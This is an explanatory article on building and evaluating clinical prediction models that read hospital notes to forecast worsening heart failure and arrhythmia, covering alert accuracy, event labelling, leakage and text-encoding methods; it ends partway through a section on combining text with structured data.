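# Predicting worsening heart failure and arrhythmia from clinical notes: calibration, false alarms and safety checks before use

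## Heart failure, arrhythmia and what notes record about them

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's existing hospital records to estimate how likely an event is within a set time. Some of these records are structured data, which is stored in fixed fields and includes vital signs, laboratory values, diagnosis codes and prescriptions. Much of the rest is clinical notes, which are free text such as admission notes, nursing notes, discharge summaries and test reports. Researchers have built models that use the notes, alone or with structured data, to estimate which heart patients will get worse or develop an abnormal heart rhythm (an arrhythmia). If the estimate passes a chosen level, the model can alert staff.

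How much good an alert can do depends on the illness. Heart failure usually gives days of warning. Some arrhythmias give none.

### Heart failure and how it worsens

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, or fills too stiffly, to supply the body without pressure building up behind it. The American Heart Association's *2026 Heart Disease and Stroke Statistics Update Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 7.7 million US adults, or 2.5%, have the condition. No single test establishes the diagnosis. *Definitions of clinical study outcome measures for cardiovascular diseases*, which sets out the terms for a European registry project, treats heart failure as a syndrome defined by typical symptoms or signs, an abnormality of the heart that explains them, and a blood test or other objective finding that backs them up.

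Doctors classify heart failure by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that leaves with each beat. They call it heart failure with reduced ejection fraction at 40% or less, and heart failure with preserved ejection fraction at 50% or more. In the preserved type, the muscle squeezes well enough but the chamber fills poorly, so a normal ejection fraction does not rule out heart failure. Adejumo, Thangaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Documentation to Assess Functional Status in Patients*, studied 34,070 people with heart failure in one Connecticut health system, and in nearly three quarters of them the latest ejection fraction was 40% or higher. Ejection fraction is also a poor guide to whether someone has got worse since last week.

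Week-to-week changes in heart failure are mostly changes in fluid. The kidneys respond to a failing heart by retaining salt and water, which collect in the lungs, legs and abdomen. The patient gets breathless on exertion and then when lying flat (orthopnoea). Lying flat causes breathlessness because fluid from the legs returns to the chest, so the patient adds pillows at night. Each litre of retained water also adds a kilogram of body weight. The usual remedy is a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water. A worsening heart failure event is an increase in symptoms and signs that needs urgent or intensified treatment, in or out of hospital. *Worsening heart failure–based hierarchical endpoints beyond HF hospitalization* (Fernández-Cisnal, Miñana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100,000 patients in which emergency departments and outpatient clinics handled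 about half of all episodes.

Symptoms of worsening heart failure build up over days before a hospital admission. Born, Azzolin and de Souza (2019), in *How long before hospital admission do the symptoms of heart failure decompensation*, asked 94 patients in a Brazilian hospital when their symptoms had begun. The median was seven days before arrival for tiredness and swelling, five for orthopnoea and three for breathlessness. These figures rely on the memories of ill patients, collected within two days of admission, and the answers varied considerably, with the middle half for breathlessness running from one day to seven. Still, a warning four days before admission leaves time to change a dose.

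Weight should be easy to use as a signal because it is a number in a fixed field, but the evidence on its predictive value is mixed. Fernández-Cisnal and colleagues count a gain of about 1.0–1.4 kg in a day, or 2.3 kg in a week, as a sign of fluid retention. Home-monitoring research cited in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a bedside monitoring system, found that weight climbs slowly over the month before a heart failure admission and again in the final week. But *Perceived symptoms as the primary indicators for 30-day heart failure readmission* reports no link between daily weights, or changes in them, and return to hospital within 30 days. If how patients feel carries information that their weight does not, the notes are the place to look for it.

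### Two arrhythmias on two clocks

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is a common irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. The heart keeps pumping, but blood can pool and clot in the upper chambers because they no longer contract properly, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, the protocol of a screening trial, reports that AF increases stroke risk fivefold and affects more than 59 million people worldwide. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, cut the stroke risk by about two thirds in patients with diagnosed AF and other risk factors. A very fast episode can need treatment the same day, but a doctor who learns of the AF two days later can usually still help prevent a stroke.

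AF can be hard to detect because it often comes and goes, and between 10% and 40% of people who have it may feel nothing, according to *Ischemic Preconditioning in Atrial Fibrillation*. Others notice palpitations, breathlessness or fatigue. Sonaglioni, Gramaglia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *The Silent Face of Atrial Fibrillation*, and in several of them deaths and clot-related events were about as frequent in patients without symptoms as in those with them. Silent AF limits what a model can detect from notes, because patients who feel nothing have no symptoms to report, and the notes will not mention the AF unless someone happens to record the heart rhythm.

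Ventricular arrhythmias arise in the heart's lower chambers, which do most of the pumping. In the worst of them, ventricular fibrillation, the muscle quivers and stops pumping blood. The treatment is an electric shock, given within minutes if possible. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (2025) followed 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed outside hospital in front of a witness. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of those who received it within six minutes of the emergency call and 75% of those who received it after more than 16 minutes. Each additional minute was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive, relative to the minute before.

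Inside a hospital, guidelines recommend giving the shock within two minutes, which is too soon for a note to be written. Morris, Couperus and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of "Real-Time" Electronic Health Record Documentation and Prospective*, compared the record of 52 cardiac arrests in an intensive care unit with the account of a nurse who was there. Although the unit had software for charting an arrest as it happened, the record showed adrenaline within five minutes in 81% of cases while the observers reported 90%, and the two often disagreed about which cases those were. The observers could see the record and might also have been wrong. Morris and colleagues also describe a survey in which most nurses admitted filling in this kind of software after the event. Notes cannot replace a monitor for detecting a rhythm that kills in minutes. At most, they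 can help to show, hours or days ahead, which patients should be wearing one.

### A short invented note

The following note is made up, but every phrase in it is of a kind that doctors write daily.

> Day 2, 16:10. 74F with HFrEF, EF 30%. SOB walking to bathroom. Sleeping on 3 pillows, was 1 last month. PND x2 this week. Ran out of furosemide 5 days before admission. Palpitations overnight, none now. Denies CP or syncope. Mother had AF. ECG to rule out AF. Plan: first dose IV furosemide today, await echo.

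A 74-year-old woman with a reduced ejection fraction gets short of breath on the way to the bathroom and has twice woken up gasping for air. She has no chest pain and has not fainted. Her doctors want an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

Her structured data would make her condition look less serious. They would include a diagnosis code for heart failure, a pulse, an oxygen level and a prescription for furosemide (a diuretic). The prescription is misleading because it suggests she was taking the drug when it had run out. Structured records usually have no field for the number of pillows a patient sleeps on, and her palpitations may have come and gone between two routine pulse checks.

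The same gap appears with the New York Heart Association class, a measure that cardiologists use every day, which runs from I (no limitation) to IV (symptoms at rest). *Discovering and identifying New York heart association classification from electronic health records* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) points out that hospitals rarely store the class in structured data. Notes include it more often, but when experts read 2,000 outpatient notes for Adejumo and colleagues, only 13.6% stated the class, and 45.7% described heart failure symptoms or recorded their absence. More than half had nothing on symptoms either way, which makes them much harder to interpret than a note that records "no breathlessness on stairs".

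Clinical notes are hard for software to interpret correctly. The invented note mentions "AF" twice, but the patient has no diagnosis of AF. One mention refers to her mother, and the other is a possibility to be checked by ECG. A plain word search would count her as a case. "Denies" applies to both chest pain and syncope, although it is next to only one of them. "Palpitations overnight, none now" describes a symptom that was present overnight but had stopped by the time of the note. PND here means paroxysmal nocturnal dyspnoea, a classic sign of heart failure, but in an ear, nose and throat clinic it means post-nasal drip.

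The last line was copied from the day before and is out of date, since the patient has already had her first dose and the echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) took place that morning. Copying like this is routine. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of every character in 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit. In notes by residents (doctors in training), 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from software templates, and the residents had typed or dictated only 16%. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of the residents' notes and found at least one error in 86% of them. Most of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. Of the 521 errors, 58 were statements that had once been true but no longer were, the kind most likely to mislead a model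 about a patient's present state. Only one reviewer judged the errors, the notes came from a single unit, and senior doctors there copied far less (17% of their text).

A less obvious problem is that delays in writing and signing notes can make them out of date by the time an algorithm reads them. In the hospital described in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes and the Preferences of Those*, only the author can see a progress note until they sign it. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on using the tone of notes in critical care, points out that text an algorithm reads at 16:00 may describe an examination from 09:00.

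### Finding, predicting and detecting

Three different jobs go under the heading of AI for heart patients, and studies often mix them.

A system that looks for an event already documented in the notes, such as AF, only has to find it in the text, and a good one can get nearly every case right. Such systems are useful for counting cases, checking quality of care and choosing patients for trials. They can also pick up facts that matter for risk. *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes on Chronic Diseases* describes one that searched discharge summaries for heart failure patients who were struggling with their diet, medication or appointments.

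Predicting a future event is different because the model may use only what was in the record at a given moment, and the outcome has not happened yet. Even the best possible reader of this woman's note could not be sure whether she would go into AF in the next 48 hours.

Detecting the heart's current rhythm from a live tracing requires no notes. The input is voltage, which an ECG machine or bedside monitor samples many times a second.

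Yang, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Cardiology*, sorted 258 studies that applied language software to cardiology text. Identification and classification made up 38.7% and prediction 26.7%. Heart failure was the subject of 27.1% and arrhythmia of 10.9%. Discharge summaries accounted for 22.1% of the document types used, and nursing notes for 3.1%. A discharge summary can show what happened during a stay and help predict readmission, but it can't help predict events during that stay because doctors write it when the stay is over. Nursing notes could help with that, since nurses write them during the stay and record symptoms such as overnight palpitations.

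Confusing the two tasks matters because software that accurately finds what a note states may not accurately predict who will deteriorate. The software that Adejumo and colleagues built to detect a stated functional class scored close to perfect at all three of their sites, but those scores don't measure how well it would predict deterioration.

### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 1,000 patients with heart failure, and 50 of them have a worsening heart failure event within 30 days. The model sends an alert for every patient whose score passes a threshold.

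| | Event follows | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of patients who later have the event, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the event, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

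When 5% of patients have the event, about seven in ten alerts from a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity are false. Patients without the event outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so the 10% of them flagged wrongly outnumber the 80% of true cases that the model catches. At a base rate of 1%, the same model would catch 8 of the 10 events among 1,000 patients and send 99 false alerts, for a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are correct) of about 7.5%. A low PPV means that nurses answer many false alerts, and a long run of these leads to slower, weaker responses, known as alarm fatigue. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is a poor guide here because, at the 5% base rate, a model that never sent an alert would score 95%, higher than this model's 89.5%.

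All of these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. Two common summaries cover every threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranks the patient with the event higher in 85% of them. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it does not measure calibration, which is whether 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. It also does not reflect how rare the event is.

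The precision-recall area does depend on how rare the event is. It is the area under a curve that plots precision (PPV) against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold changes. Random guessing scores roughly the base rate, which is 0.05 in the table, so an area of 0.40 can be good for a rare event but poor for a common one.

AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can differ widely on the same data. At Greenwich Hospital, one of the sites in the study by Adejumo and colleagues, only 23 of 500 expert-read notes stated a functional class. With every class given equal weight, the software's AUROC there was 0.94 and its precision-recall area was 0.45. Both numbers are uncertain because the 23 notes were spread over four classes, but a reader who saw only the AUROC would have thought the software performed much better than it did.

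## Defining the event and the moment of prediction

The 1,000-patient example assumed that 50 patients had a worsening heart failure event. In practice, researchers have to decide which patients count as having had an event, using records that hospitals keep for care and billing, and when the model makes its prediction. Either decision can make the same model look excellent or useless.

### Codes and committees

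The easiest label to obtain is a diagnosis code. When a patient leaves a US hospital, staff record a principal discharge diagnosis (the main reason for the stay) and a list of secondary ones. The usual shortcut is to count a stay as a heart failure event if heart failure is the principal diagnosis.

Diagnosis codes both overcount and undercount worsening heart failure. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* (2025), a study of two Boston hospitals, cites an estimate that about 40% of stays with a principal heart failure code are not confirmed as heart failure when someone reads the full record. Other patients have worsening heart failure without that code. Kaiser Permanente, a US health system that both insures and treats its members, explains in *Hospitalizations for worsening heart failure are likely higher than current statistics suggest*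 that the patient may have several overlapping illnesses, or that "shortness of breath" may be recorded as the principal diagnosis and the heart failure that caused it as a secondary one.

Clinical trials use experts instead. Under *The GUIDE-HF protocol*, written for a trial of diuretic treatment guided by body-fluid measurements, an independent committee checks every suspected event against definitions fixed in advance, without knowing which treatment the patient received. A third reader can settle disagreements. The resulting labels are about as good as labels get, but the process is far too slow for hundreds of thousands of stays. The labels also depend on the trial's definition of an event. *Long-term efficacy and impact on rehospitalization of Qishen granules*, another trial protocol, counts only unscheduled admissions of more than 24 hours, which excludes a patient who gets an intravenous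 diuretic in the emergency department and goes home that evening.

### The Kaiser Permanente rules

Ambrosy, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *A Natural Language Processing-Based Approach for Identifying Hospitalizations for Worsening Heart Failure*, wrote a definition of this kind as rules that a computer can apply to every stay. A stay counts if the record contains all of the following:

1. At least one symptom, which is something the patient reports, such as breathlessness.
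2. At least two objective findings, including at least one sign. A sign is something an examiner sees or hears, such as swollen legs or crackles in the lungs. The other finding can be a second sign or a test result, such as fluid on a chest X-ray.
3. At least two doses of an intravenous loop diuretic (the family that includes furosemide), or new dialysis.

Language-processing software searches the notes for the symptoms and signs. The study included only stays with heart failure anywhere among the discharge diagnoses and excluded observation stays, in which a hospital watches a patient without formally admitting them.

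The invented note about the 74-year-old woman would not meet the rules on its own. It records more than enough symptoms but no examination findings, so the signs would have to come from another note. Its line about a first dose of furosemide is copied, so it can't be used to count doses. She may well still meet the rules by midnight, based on her whole record.

The treatment rule excludes stable patients whose notes mention long-standing swelling, but it also makes the label depend on doctors' decisions. If a patient gets worse and the doctor doubles the tablet dose, or nobody notices, that does not count as an event under the rules.

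Ambrosy and colleagues applied the rules to 287,992 hospital stays by 118,002 patients in Northern California from 2010 to 2019. Heart failure was the principal diagnosis in 65,357 stays, and 58,042 of these (88.8%) met the rules. It was a secondary diagnosis in the other 222,635, and 62,764 of those (28.2%) met the rules. In total there were 120,806 events, and heart failure was a secondary diagnosis in more than half of them.

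The paper concludes that the burden may be more than double what principal diagnoses suggest. The rules identify 2.08 times as many stays as the 58,042 principal-diagnosis stays that met them, but only 1.85 times as many as the full 65,357 that a count of principal codes would include. The share of principal-diagnosis stays that met the rules, 88.8%, is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 40% of principal codes fail on review. The two figures come from different hospitals and different standards of proof, and a documented symptom, two findings and two doses of diuretic may be an easier standard to meet than review by a panel of physicians.

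The same group then studied emergency department visits and observation stays (Hamilton, Ambrosy and colleagues, 2024, *Applying natural language processing to identify emergency department and observation encounters*). They found that 8,407 encounters, or 22%, met the criteria, including 3,909 emergency visits and 4,498 observation stays. Heart failure was not the primary diagnosis in 3,983 of the 8,407, nearly half. The most common primary diagnosis in those cases was breathlessness, which is consistent with Kaiser's explanation. Hamilton and colleagues also warn that counting primary diagnoses may instead overestimate events among observation stays.

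In Southern California the rules made less difference. *Rule-based natural language processing to examine variation in worsening heart failure hospitalizations* (Mefford, Ambrosy and colleagues, 2024) followed 44,863 adults with heart failure, and 23.5% of them had at least one hospital stay that met the rules. The adjusted rate was 12.7 events per 100 person-years (100 people followed for a year each) by the rules and 9.3 by principal code, so the rules gave a rate 37% higher. The difference was 16% in people with a reduced ejection fraction and 46% in those aged 75 or over. The rules also added a disproportionate number of events among Asian and Pacific Islander patients and among people with a preserved ejection fraction.

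If a prediction model is trained on principal codes, its labels will therefore miss a larger share of events in some groups than in others, and testing the model against the same codes would not reveal this.

### Software as the adjudicator

Rules catch only wording that somebody thought of. The alternative is to train software on human judgements and let it label the remaining notes. For the two-hospital Boston study, five annotators read 2,800 notes and recorded for each whether its writer affirmed a diagnosis of heart failure. A simple statistical model then used keyword counts, diagnosis codes and prescriptions to reproduce their answers, with an AUROC of 0.968. At the chosen cutoff, it found 97% of the notes that the annotators had marked positive, and 81% of the notes it flagged were positive. When the model was trained at one hospital and tested at the other, the AUROC was 0.927 in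 one direction and 0.968 in the other.

These figures are good, but the label only records whether the patient has heart failure at all, which is much easier to establish than whether it got worse this week. Each note had one annotator, so nobody knows how often annotators would have agreed. Some errors came from text that was not about the patient, such as template instructions to tell the doctor "if you have CHF" (congestive heart failure).

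Large language models can attempt the committee's job. Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 an adjudication committee's guidelines and had it decide whether deaths in Eli Lilly's drug trials were cardiovascular. The model considered each possible cause in turn before answering. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 68% of cases, and Meta's Llama 3 in 65%. That is poor for a yes-or-no question, and accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the deaths were cardiovascular.

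The first step, extracting facts from the records, went better, since 96% of the extracted events were correct, though the software missed 29% of those present. A second language model graded the first model's reasoning for 100 patients and rated it as identifying the relevant time frames in only 31% of cases. Weakness on timing is especially serious for a prediction label, which needs a date as well as a yes or no. However, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, and current models may do much better.

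*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (2025) reports that a model built for the task outperformed human adjudicators in a study based on 1,046 interview vignettes. The task was to determine whether a patient had died, been admitted to hospital or taken a medicine, which is easier than deciding whether fluid overload or pneumonia caused an admission.

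### How the label changes the results

In the Northern California data, the base rate of heart failure events for the same patients and stays is 22.7% if the label is based on principal diagnosis codes and 41.9% if it is based on the rules. Switching from the rules to the codes turns 62,764 events into non-events, so any correct alerts for those stays would become false alerts. Probabilities calibrated to one label will also be too high or too low for the other. The same choice arises in predicting atrial fibrillation, where the label can come from a diagnosis code, an ECG or a sentence in a note.

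*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model against three established definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The study used data from 198,494 hospital encounters in New England. The model, from the record-software company Epic, uses only structured data.

| | Sepsis-3 (research) | SEP-1 (quality reporting) | ASE (surveillance) |
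|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The best definition for the model depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC and the longest warning, but Sepsis-3, which the hospitals used to train the model, gives a much higher PPV than the others. When two published models use different definitions, differences in their results partly reflect the definitions.

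### Index time, prediction window and lead time

The index time is the moment the model makes a prediction, and it may use only information that was visible by then. The prediction window is the period after the index time in which an event counts. If the index time is 08:00 on Tuesday and the window is 48 hours, an alert is correct if the event occurs at 07:00 on Thursday but false if it occurs at 09:00. Lead time is the interval between the first correct alert and the event.

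Lead time depends on when the event starts, and the start of worsening heart failure can be defined in several ways. It could be the evening the patient first needed an extra pillow, the arrival at hospital, the first intravenous dose, or the second dose, which is the earliest point at which the Kaiser rules can be met. Patients interviewed by Born and colleagues said their swelling began about a week before admission. An alert two days before admission therefore has a lead time of two days if the event starts at admission, but comes about five days late if it starts with the swelling.

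Lead time can be measured from an event with a recorded time. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) starts from the beginning of a treatment, such as mechanical ventilation, and works backwards through vital signs and laboratory results, using fixed rules to find candidate onset times. It defines lead time as the interval between the first matching alert and the start of treatment. This measure depends partly on when doctors act, so late treatment can make the model appear to warn earlier.

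A model that runs all day makes hundreds of predictions per patient, and researchers have to choose which of them to score. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, compared three common methods on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin, using vital signs, laboratory values and other structured data to predict sepsis:

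- Fixed-horizon scoring takes one prediction at a set time before onset, say six hours. Nobody at the bedside knows when it is six hours before onset.
- Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest score before onset.
- Continuous evaluation scores every prediction and asks whether sepsis followed within the window.

The same model had an AUROC of 0.61 with a fixed six-hour horizon and 0.67 with continuous evaluation. Peak scoring gave a result close to that of continuous evaluation, but it is biased because longer stays produce more scores, which raises the maximum by chance alone. Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so researchers must either follow them to the end of the stay or assign them an artificial onset time.

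The gap can be much wider. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a later version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. Taking the highest score per stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, while evaluating every prediction gave 0.62 and 4%. The per-stay figures measure whether the model ever flagged the right patients, so the per-prediction figures are more useful to a nurse looking at a current score.

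### How leakage gets in

Leakage occurs when the input contains information that would not exist at the time of a real prediction, or that gives away the label. The obvious example is using the discharge summary to predict an event earlier in the stay, because the summary already reports that event. Discharge codes cause the same problem, and both are easy to remove.

Notes filed late are harder to spot. If a research database stores a note under the examination time of 09:00, but the doctor signed it at 16:00, a model tested at noon receives text that a live system would not have had until 16:00 and that may already describe the afternoon's deterioration. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, recommend freezing the record as it stood at the index time. This requires distinguishing when staff took a blood sample, when the laboratory produced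 the result and when it appeared on screen. The final contents of a database are unsuitable because staff continue to correct and add to entries.

A third form of leakage occurs when the same material supplies both the label and the input. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) compares models that reached accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% without leakage. When the inputs included the components of the disease's definition, the models rebuilt the diagnostic rule, and every one reached an accuracy of at least 98.75% and an AUROC of 1.

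Labels made from text can lead to the same mistake. In a 2022 Kaiser study that extended the rules to clinic visits, the software took symptoms and signs from text written within 72 hours of each encounter, according to the cardiology news site CRTonline. A researcher who uses those labels to train a model on notes has to exclude any note written after the patient arrived, since it may contain the words that made the label positive. If the 72 hours also include time before the encounter, notes from that period pose a subtler problem. They existed at the index time, but a mention of breathlessness in one of them both helps to satisfy the rules and serves as input to the model, which may then learn which patients' doctors write more down. The Boston software would also be a bad starting point for prediction, because it counts codes and prescriptions from up to 18 months before or after the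 note. Later records are harmless for deciding whether someone has heart failure, but a forecast can't use them because they don't exist yet when it is made.

Under the Kaiser rules, the event's treatment criterion is two intravenous doses. A model that runs an hour after the first dose already has half of that criterion in its input. It will score well, but the doctor who ordered the dose will learn nothing from the alert.

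### Recognising what clinicians already suspect

The best-known test of this problem also concerns sepsis and structured data. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The model produced a score every 20 minutes, and antibiotics were among its inputs. They took the highest score in each stay before a cut-off time and changed only that time. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which suggested a doctor was considering sepsis.

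| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The usual test counts all predictions made before the criteria are met, so it credited the model for predictions based on those orders.

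Part of the fall in AUROC occurred because less information exists early in a stay. The median number of clinical orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders in it. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than Epic's. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the figures. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, which leaves time for about 15 scores, while a patient without sepsis or any suspicious order could have about 250 over a typical stay. Do and colleagues' argument implies that the longer series will tend to have the higher maximum. The model was therefore probably better than its AUROC of 0.47 suggests, but it is hard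 to read the table as evidence of useful early warning.

The result does not hold for every model, so a developer has to run the check on each version. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on the second version of Epic's model, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. Stopping at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order made no difference under two of the definitions and a small difference under the third. Stopping at the first lactate order cut the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it found no significant degradation. The area under the precision-recall curve rose to 0.38 at the same time, probably because the mix of patients had changed. Yang and colleagues cite another test of the updated model, across several centres, in which the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

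There is reason to expect trouble, though, because a doctor's decision to order a test can be as informative as the result. Yang and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the care team's actions. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, these models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

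Notes make this dependence stronger because doctors write down their suspicions. "Looks wet, will start IV diuresis" is an excellent predictor of a worsening heart failure event, but the person who wrote it already knows. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future sepsis models could gain accuracy by extracting the suspicion of infection from notes. They may well be right, but such a model should not get credit for warning the team before anyone had noticed. It could still help a night doctor with 60 patients who has not read the note, or help rank patients who are already under investigation.

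Yang and colleagues do not count a note or order that was visible at the index time as leakage, but Kamran and colleagues call it label leakage. Under the narrower definition, a model can pass every timestamp check and still fail when used before doctors suspect a problem. External validation will not settle whether a model has this weakness if doctors at the second hospital order the same tests for the same reasons.

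### An onset judged independently

A warning before the recorded onset proves little if that onset is based on the doctors' own actions. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. By comparison, the median lead time of 3.4 hours in Dutta and colleagues' study looks less like early warning. The comparison is rough because the cases were different and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a vignette than on a busy ward.

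Yang and colleagues propose to establish the onset separately. Reviewers read a patient's record as it stood at each of a series of set times and judge whether the patient had departed from the expected course. They do not know the later treatment, the outcome or the model's output, and the records reviewed include those of patients who never had a recorded event. The onset lies between the last "no" and the first "yes". The researchers also choose an observable event, such as the first relevant test order, to approximate when the clinicians noticed the change, and repeat the analysis with other plausible choices.

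In an invented example, reviewers see nothing wrong with a heart failure patient at 06:00 and a clear change at 12:00, and a doctor orders intravenous furosemide at 20:00. An alert at 05:00 would predict a change that was not yet visible. An alert at 09:00 could have come before or after the onset, because the reviewers can only place the onset between 06:00 and 12:00. An alert at 15:00 would come five hours before the order, which is what a hospital wants. An alert at 21:00 would be late, but would still count as a success if it were tested against the discharge code.

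The proposal has not yet been tested on real patients, and the review would be expensive. Yang and colleagues suggest limiting the manual part to a sample. They also concede that the first order shows when a doctor acted, and that the doctor's first private worry is not recorded. If the model reads notes, the reviewers would have them too, and a reviewer who reads "worried about fluid overload" at 12:00 is no longer judging the patient's condition independently of the doctor. Hiding the doctor's impressions and leaving only the observations would help, but the two are hard to separate in a sentence such as "more breathless than yesterday, looks unwell".

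## Predicting worsening heart failure from notes

Few published models use notes to predict worsening heart failure itself. Most predict events that are easier to date, such as death, transfer to intensive care or admission for any reason, so most evidence on what notes add comes from studies of those outcomes.

Titles are a poor guide to what a study predicted. "Heart failure prediction" often means working out whether a patient has heart failure at all. *A Natural Language Processing-Based Approach for Early Detection of Heart Failure Onset* is about first diagnosis, and its language software appears to have used coded diagnoses, procedures, medicines and laboratory tests rather than notes.

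### Turning a sentence into numbers

The invented note about the 74-year-old woman includes the line "Sleeping on 3 pillows, was 1 last month." A cardiologist reads this as worsening orthopnoea. A prediction model works on numbers, so software must first convert the line into numbers. The main methods for doing this differ in how much of the line's meaning they preserve.

The simplest method, TF-IDF, is to count how often each word appears in a note and weight the counts. The weight is usually log(N/n), where N is the number of notes and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 notes, a word that appears in 50 of them gets a weight of 5.3 (with natural logarithms), and a word that appears in all of them gets zero. A classifier then learns how far each word raises or lowers the risk, and "pillows" may well be a useful word. But counts ignore word order. Swapping the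 numbers in "pillows at night: 1 last month, 3 now" would describe a patient who is getting better, but the counts would stay the same.

Medical concept codes help when doctors write the same thing in different ways. Software searches the text for medical terms and replaces each with a code from a standard vocabulary, so "SOB", "dyspnoea" and "short of breath" can share one code, even across hospitals. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* also adds the broader concepts above each one found, then applies TF-IDF weights to the codes. A classifier that has seen few cases of orthopnoea can then still learn from other kinds of breathlessness. The pillow line is hard for this method because it contains no symptom name. Unless someone has added "sleeping on 3 pillows" to the dictionary, the software may find nothing, and even a correct code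 for orthopnoea would lose the change from one pillow to three.

A clinical language model represents a piece of text as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (often 768). The model has learned from a large body of text which words occur in which contexts, so its numbers for "3" depend on nearby words such as "pillows" and "was 1". Many such models add a marker at the start of the text, and researchers train a classifier on the marker's numbers, which serve as a summary of the whole passage. An embedding can in principle distinguish three pillows from one, but nobody can confirm that it does by reading the numbers. Many of these models also accept only short texts, so researchers have to cut or split long notes.

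The last method is to give the note to a large language model and ask whether the patient will die or get worse. This needs no training on local patients, and a capable model can work out that extra pillows suggest fluid in the lungs. But if the model answers only "yes" or "no", nobody can rank the patients by risk or adjust the threshold. It is better to read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. If it gives 0.30 to "yes", 0.50 to "no" and 0.20 to everything else, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 0.375.

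### Joining text to structured data

The woman's record also has a pulse, a potassium level and a list of prescriptions. A model usually combines these with the text in one of three places.

Early fusion joins the note embedding and the structured values into one list before training, so an embedding of 768 numbers and a set of 41 structured values give a single classifier 809 inputs. This is easy to build, but the 768 embedding numbers can outweigh the 41 structured values, especially with few patients to learn from.

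In intermediate fusion, separate layers of a neural network process the text and the structured data, and later layers learn from the combined results. The network can include a gate, a set of learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that scale parts of the input differently for each patient. A gate could learn to give the text less weight when a note is nearly empty.

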